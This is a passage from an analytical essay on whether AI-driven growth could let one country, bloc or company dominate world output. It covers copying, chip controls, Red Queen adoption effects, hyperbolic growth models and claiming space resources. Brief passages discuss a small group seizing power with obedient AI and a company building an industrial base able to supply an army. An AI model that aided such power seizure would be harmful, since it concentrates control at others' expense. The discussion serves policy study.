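Export controls on chips affect both terms of the equation. With fewer chips, a follower does less research of its own, which raises Δ, and takes longer to reproduce what others have found, which lowers κ. It may also be unable to run what it has copied. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Despite the controls, Chinese developers have stayed about three months behind, which suggests that scarce chips have so far limited how widely they can offer their models more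 than how good the models are.

Secrecy could become easier as agents take over research. Scientists who change employers take years of knowledge with them, but agents stay, so a laboratory with fewer human researchers has fewer people who could leave or leak secrets. However, theft becomes a greater danger, because anyone who copied the agents would also get their skills.

Closed developers may also pull ahead by training on feedback from their users, as Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts. Governments could restrict open-weight models too. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the model of combined feedback loops, has argued that a leader might even deliberately block diffusion.

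### What keeps copying fast

Companies behind the leaders have their own reasons to spread the technology. Krywko explains that Moonshot could reach users it had no capacity to serve by releasing Kimi K3's weights, because other companies could then run the model on their own computers. As long as some developer close to the frontier gains from giving its models away, the leaders cannot stop the technology from spreading by keeping their own models closed.

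Followers also employ many of the people who could make the next discovery. CFR reports that about 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. A large research staff lowers Δ because the follower discovers more by itself. It also raises κ because its researchers can understand a competitor's publication or rebuild a method from a hint. Knowing that something is possible also helps. For example, researchers simplified the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days.

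AI makes this kind of reconstruction cheaper. Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could work backwards from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. For six releases, the model turned the fixes into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Reconstructing a rival's training method from its products is much harder, but if agents get better at it, κ will rise along with the leader's own research speed.

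Copying also weakens the leader's feedback loop by lowering the price the leader can charge. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that the model launched at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, while Moonshot's own benchmarks showed the two as about equal. When such a competitor forces the leader to cut prices, the leader has less money for chips.

### When every firm adopts

Firms that use AI can lose their advantage without anyone copying a model, because their competitors can buy the same tools. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes what happens when AI raises output per task and each firm's market share is proportional to its output.

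Suppose two firms each make 100 units and customers always spend $200 in total, so the price is $1. One firm gives its agents autonomy and makes 120 units. The price falls to 91 cents, the adopter's revenue rises to $109 and its competitor's falls to $91. When the competitor follows, the price falls to 83 cents and each firm's revenue returns to $100. Each firm expects to gain market share by adopting, but the gains cancel out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

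In their main model, firms automate even if they end up worse off, because the firm that automates keeps the whole cost saving, while every firm in the industry loses sales when displaced workers spend less. Suppose there are two firms, and automating a task saves the firm that does it $40 but reduces the industry's sales by $60, split equally between the two. The table shows how one firm's profit changes for each task.

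| | The other firm holds back | The other firm automates |
|---|---|---|
| This firm holds back | $0 | −$30 |
| This firm automates | +$10 | −$20 |

Each firm gains $10 a task by automating, whether or not its competitor does. Both therefore automate, and each ends up $20 a task worse off than if neither had. An agreement not to automate would help both firms, but each would gain by breaking it. If only one firm automates, the other falls $40 a task behind, and it closes that gap by automating too.

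The losses depend on what happens to the workers. If they find better-paid jobs, automation increases sales, and firms automate too little because each captures only part of the benefit. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also acknowledge that their measure of welfare omits the benefit of lower prices to buyers. Market-share gains cancel out whatever happens to the workers, but only if all firms can get equally good AI. Because the firms in the model choose only once, it cannot show what would happen if one firm's agents kept improving faster than its competitors could match.

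### Whether slow organisations hold back leaders too

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to stay widely available. They argue that how fast society transforms will depend more on how fast people and organisations can change than on progress in AI. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They treat such delays as something to reform, and ask, for instance, how computer simulation could make testing faster.

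If trials take six years for everyone, a leader that finds a drug in one month brings it to market only five months before a rival that takes six months to find it. The rival's whole process takes about 7% longer, even though its discovery takes six times as long. Slow organisations therefore reduce the value of a lead even when they delay both sides equally. A three-month lead in an economy that grows by 3% a year is worth less than 1% of output.

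But organisations differ in how quickly they change, and the fastest are not always those with the best models. CFR considers the use of AI fairly independent of its development. It cites a Microsoft report that ranked countries by the share of people using generative AI in the second half of 2025. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among the highest, while the United States, which leads in developing frontier models, ranked only 24th. A state that cannot build the best models could therefore get more out of AI than the state that builds them. Among firms, size seems to help. In a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, larger firms used AI more. Only 7% of all firms used it significantly, and the most common obstacle was a lack of skills.

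AI developers face fewer of these delays in their own research. They can test a training method without clinical trials, and their staff already know the tools, while most firms in the European survey used AI infrequently or not at all. Slow adoption by customers would limit a leading developer's revenue, but not its agents' work on the next model.

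## How much faster growth would have to be to produce dominance

A firm dominates when it has most of a market, and a state dominates when it produces most of the world's output. Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is a stronger condition: an actor's lead in technology and other strengths must be "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Tom Davidson starts from Bostrom's definition in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which examines whether the leading AI country could gain such an advantage through growth alone.

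A majority of world output may not be enough for dominance. The American economy is many times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia because Russia could respond with nuclear weapons. A country with 90% of world output might be able to develop technology to disable a rival's nuclear forces, but it would still have to do so, and Davidson sets military questions aside.

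A lasting cost advantage can be enough for a firm to dominate its market, but a state cannot come to dominate world output through a one-time productivity gain. People and factories in other countries keep producing even if they are less productive, so the state has to keep growing faster than they do.

### Years to a majority

Suppose a country starts with 25% of world output, about the American share at market exchange rates. Everyone else together produces three times as much. The country's output therefore has to triple relative to theirs before it reaches half the total, and rise 27-fold before it reaches 90%. With a constant growth advantage Δ, moving from a share p to a share q takes

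t = (1/Δ) · ln[ q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q)) ]

| Starting share | Target | 2 extra points a year | 10 extra points | 50 extra points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50% | 55 years | 11 years | 2.2 years |
| 25% | 90% | 165 years | 33 years | 6.6 years |
| 5% | 50% | 147 years | 29 years | 5.9 years |
| 5% | 90% | 257 years | 51 years | 10 years |

The faster growth has to continue until the country becomes dominant. If a country with 25% of world output grew ten percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world for only five years, its share would rise to about 35% and stay there once growth rates were equal again. A one-time output gain of 20% would raise its share to 28.6%. To reach half of world output through a one-time gain, the country would have to triple its production while nobody else gained anything.

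The country would need an even larger growth advantage if others copied its technology. If output kept pace with technology and followers closed the gap at a rate of 0.5 a year, the country would need an advantage of more than 55 percentage points a year to ever reach half of world output.

### The first Great Divergence, and forecasts of a second

During the Great Divergence, industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. Angus Maddison's table *World GDP, 20 Countries and Regional Totals, 0–1998 A.D* gives a rough idea of how fast. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together produced 26% of world output in 1820 and 55% in 1913. They grew only 1.4 percentage points a year faster than the rest of the world, but did so for 93 years. By 1998 their share had fallen to 46%.

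No single country came close to producing a majority of world output. The United States outgrew the rest of the world by about 2.3 percentage points a year from 1820 to 1950, partly because its population grew about fifteenfold, and its share reached 27%. Japan outgrew it by 4.3 points a year from 1950 to 1973, which raised its share from 3.0% to 7.7%, but the share was still 7.7% in 1998. Japan had grown quickly by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, and that advantage disappeared as it caught up.

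Sceptics think that trade and copying will prevent lasting gaps in growth in the same way. A country that closes itself off grows slowly because it has to make everything itself, while one that trades shares the gains with its partners. If every deal benefits both sides by the same amount, a country with 25 units of output can grow faster than the rest of the world with 75, but its share of total output can't rise above 50%. For example, after each side has gained 75 units, the country has 100 and the rest have 150, so its share is 40%. The weakest part of this argument is the assumption of an equal split, because a country that sold something nobody else could make might demand more.

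*Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, considers whether AI will cause a second divergence. Eight of the nine estimates it collects are level effects, ranging from about 1% to 45% of GDP. Even if the United States got the largest of these gains and other countries got nothing, the US share of world output would rise only from 25% to 33%.

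The ninth estimate comes from a 2001 paper by the economist Robin Hanson, in which machines can do every human task and output grows by 45% a year. If one country grew that fast while the others stayed at 3%, its share of world output would rise from 25% to 50% in just over three years and to 90% in under ten. But Hanson's figure is for the whole world, and the Council of Economic Advisers mostly leaves AI of that kind out of its analysis.

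American companies attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with $9 billion in China. In May 2025 the United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the total. But the best models from seven countries were within 11 months of one another, and Americans accounted for 19% of ChatGPT traffic. Many developing countries had also been growing faster than the richest ones for 25 years. The paper presents American dominance in AI as a policy goal, but none of its eight level estimates would give the United States a majority of world output.

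### When larger economies grow faster

Davidson's main argument depends on hyperbolic growth. Once AI and robots can do all human work, a country can turn output into more labour, which produces more output, so growth speeds up as the economy expands. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect a large acceleration. His formula for output is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t)

where Y₀ is output at the start and k measures how strongly growth responds to size. The formula follows from a growth rate of k·Y, which means that an economy twice as large grows twice as fast.

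Suppose two rivals both start with an output of 1, and autonomy then gives one of them a single 20% gain.

| kt | Smaller economy | Larger economy | Ratio | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 30 | 6 | 86% |

If the smaller economy initially grows at 3% a year, it reaches the second row after 17 years and the third after 27. In year 27, it is growing at 15% a year and the larger economy at 90%. The two have the same policies and the same k after the initial gain, so the lead in output alone has produced the lead in growth. The larger economy's output becomes infinite after about 28 years, so the formula must stop applying before then.

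Adopting autonomy later does not close the gap. If the smaller economy gets its own 20% gain after 17 years, its output rises to 2.4, against the leader's 3, and the leader then pulls away again. Under ordinary exponential growth, the same late gain would have closed the gap. The larger economy is always 5.6 years ahead on the same path, but 5.6 years of growth add more and more output.

Part of the case for hyperbolic growth is historical, because growth seems to have sped up as the world economy expanded. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* argues that estimates of premodern growth are too unreliable to show this. It also finds that the economist Michael Kremer's leading model of the pattern may no longer predict hyperbolic growth when fitted to newer data. An essay on long-run growth from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy notes that any system whose growth rate rises with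 its size is unstable and could collapse as well as explode. Davidson relies less on history than on the loop from output to labour, which nobody has yet observed in a whole economy.

A leader might also pull away without AI that improves itself. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two economies with gaps in technology, AI use and hardware. Using AI widely produces data that improves it, and the profits pay for more hardware. In simulations with thousands of different assumptions, the follower falls ever further behind if these feedback loops are stronger than forces such as copying, and otherwise catches up.

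Sytsma also finds that a follower gains much more by responding while the gap is small. In the hyperbolic example, the smaller economy needs 20% more output to catch up at the start, but six times as much after 27 years. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's shorter essay with the same title, adds that cheaper models like DeepSeek's can close a gap in capability without closing the gaps in use and infrastructure. The simulations assume that AI can replace human labour completely and that developers can keep it under control, so they leave out the risk of losing control, which might make a rival hold back on autonomy.

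### Trade and the 50% threshold

A country's own size cannot determine its growth rate. If it did, drawing a border through the middle of a country would halve growth on both sides, even if people and goods crossed as freely as before. Davidson therefore applies the formula to trading blocs. If the United States has 25% of world output and the other countries trade with one another, they form a bloc with 75%, which grows faster than the United States. A country or group of allies therefore needs more than half of world output before it can grow faster than the rest of the world.

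He also doubts that the United States could bargain its way up from 25% to half. If it refused to trade, it would shrink relative to everyone else, so it could not credibly threaten to refuse.

An early lead in AI might let a country dominate the world economy. Davidson notes that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, from 1% to 8%. If America's output rose eightfold relative to the rest of the world's, from 1:3 to 8:3, its share would grow from 25% to 73%. The same relative rise would take China's share from 20% to 67%.

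The comparison is generous because it includes more than two centuries before the industrial revolution. In Maddison's figures, British output rose 3.4-fold relative to the rest of the world's between 1700 and 1870. The same rise would take the United States from about 25% of world output to 53%. But Maddison also adjusted for price differences between countries, and on that basis the US share today is nearer 15% than 25%. Starting from 15%, it would reach only 37%.

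Allies could reach the threshold sooner. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together have slightly over half of world output. But a bloc with a thin majority would take a long time to become dominant, as the next table shows. The table uses the hyperbolic formula and assumes that the other bloc initially grows at 3% a year.

| Leading bloc's starting share | Years until it has 90% | Time its output takes to double by then |
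|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 33 | 3 weeks |
| 60% | 21 | 12 months |
| 73% | 10 | 22 months |

A bloc with 50.5% would reach 90% only if its whole economy, including its buildings and power stations, could eventually double in three weeks. Davidson thinks doubling times of weeks are plausible at the limits of technology. If growth levelled off at one doubling a year, the bloc would still have only a slim majority when the acceleration ended. A bloc with 73% could reach 90% without such extreme growth.

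### The cost of cutting off suppliers

No country makes everything it needs. Making advanced chips, for example, takes many steps in different countries, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover how to build those machines.

Davidson supposes that a sudden break in trade would cut every country's output by two thirds. A leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards and could then outgrow the rest. If output were doubling every year, the leader's output would recover within two years. The leader could also separate gradually and accept slower growth for a while, or use the threat of a break to get a trade deal that preserved its lead.

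This works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. If the leader starts with 60% of output, and its output falls to a third while everyone else's falls to half, the two sides end up producing the same amount and the leader loses its majority. Its suppliers could also sell to one another during the break, while the leader was still learning to replace them.

### Keeping the technology at home

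The objection Davidson finds most convincing is that other countries would copy the leader's technology. A leader that wanted to outgrow the world would have to prevent this, and its own companies would make that difficult. When an AI company sells its services to a German manufacturer, both make money. But the sale also helps other German firms learn how the technology works, which reduces the leading country's future share of world output. Neither company has a reason to care about that, so the government would have to ban sales that make the country richer.

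The temptation to sell would be strong because AI that can do mental work is worth more when combined with factories, raw materials and manual workers, most of which are outside any one country. Davidson expects American AI to direct workers in existing German factories to build the first advanced robots in Germany, which would then build the next generation there. If several AI companies competed for the work, the factory owners might keep most of the profit, but an AI company with no competitors could keep much more of it.

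Davidson thinks a leading country could probably outgrow the world if it tried hard to stop its technology from spreading, but he is unsure whether any country would try. Cutting off friendly democracies would make Americans poorer and offend many of them. He suggests the attempt might still happen if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to control the economy, or if the United States and its allies extended their controls on chip exports to shut out authoritarian countries.

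A group that left the rest of the world behind would set a precedent that could threaten its own members. If a hundred people had equal shares of the world's output, 51 of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, and then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a common ideology could hold a bloc together, or AI might help its members make binding promises. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

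### Whether a smaller country could do it

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of the *AI 2027* scenario, thinks Davidson overestimates how much copying would help other countries keep up. If AI makes one country's technology advance a hundred times as fast as normal, he argues, people elsewhere will still need months to take its products apart and learn how to make them, and by then the products will be obsolete. At that speed, a six-month lead equals fifty years of ordinary progress. Kokotajlo believes that even a country as small as Israel could outgrow the rest of the world with such a lead if nobody attacked or blockaded it, and that a company might do so too.

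Davidson replies that the followers would have AI as well. Suppose a human team needs a year to copy a product, and in that year the leader makes a hundred years of ordinary progress. If the followers' AI can copy the product fifty times as fast, it needs about a week, and the leader makes only two years of progress in that time. So the disagreement is largely about how good the followers' AI would be while the lead lasted. Today's lag of about three months supports Davidson's view, but in a sudden acceleration, the same lag could mean that the leader's AI does research a hundred times as fast as people while the followers' AI barely helps.

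Davidson and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much the leader would need other companies. Davidson thinks ASML could hold out for a large share of the profits, since within six months it could sell to the second-best AI developer instead. Kokotajlo expects the leader's AI to find a way around ASML, perhaps by outbidding ASML for its suppliers. Davidson answers that rebuilding what ASML has would take many months, and the leader might lose its lead in that time.

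How fast a country can build also matters, because it cannot outgrow the world without factories, mines and power stations. If factories and robots took a year to double, a six-month lead in AI would end before the leader's industry had doubled once.

### One company against the world

Davidson considers it unlikely but surprisingly plausible that a single company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its research before its competitors and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then control nearly all the world's capacity for mental work, but hardly any of the world's factories and machines.

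The world has about $400 trillion of physical capital, roughly four times its yearly output. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If its capital doubled every month, it would have

$1 trillion × 2⁹ = $512 trillion

at the end, more than the rest of the world. Even the first trillion would be a stretch, since it is nearly as much as Wachter and Wachter estimate that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will invest together in 2027.

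The result is very sensitive to the doubling time.

| Time for capital to double | Company's capital after nine months | Time to pass $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 9 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 2.2 years |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson estimates a doubling time of about a year just after AI can do all human work, which would leave the company far short. He later decided that the calculation should start from the more powerful AI that would exist after a burst of automated research, which made him think success more likely. Anthropic's revenue doubled about every ten weeks in the second quarter of 2026, its faster quarter, but revenue can rise that quickly because more people pay for a service, whereas doubling physical capital requires building a second factory for every existing one.

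The table also keeps the rest of the world's capital fixed at $400 trillion, although other firms would be investing too. The company would also need its government not to intervene while it built an industrial base that could supply an army. One advantage a company has over a country is that its managers can simply refuse sales that would help competitors catch up.

### Using a temporary lead to take something lasting

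A leader does not need faster growth to become dominant if it can use a temporary lead to take something it can keep. Europeans took much of the Americas and Australasia with the help of better ships and weapons. Other countries later copied the ships and weapons, but they did not get the land. In 1998 the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand still produced 25% of the world's output.

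Davidson thinks space could play the same role. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest could have an economy vastly larger than any on Earth. Suppose a country had 90% of world output because its technology was far ahead. Once it reached the limits of what technology can do, other countries would catch up and its share would fall. But if it had already claimed 90% of the solar system's energy, it could keep its lead even after everyone had the same technology.

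A country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of those resources, especially if other countries anticipated this and raced to claim their own. Its share would then be no larger than before, but harder to lose. Alternatively, the first country to arrive might claim nearly everything, and a lead of a few months could then matter more than decades of faster growth. Davidson leaves open which is more likely.

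The outcome then depends on whether the lead lasts long enough to take the resource and whether anyone can take it back. A one-time gain could meet both conditions. Even if autonomy gave one side a six-month lead that never grew, a rival that held back from autonomy could lose permanently if six months were enough to claim the resource or disable the rival's weapons. The same lead would matter much less if everything worth having already had an owner able to defend it.
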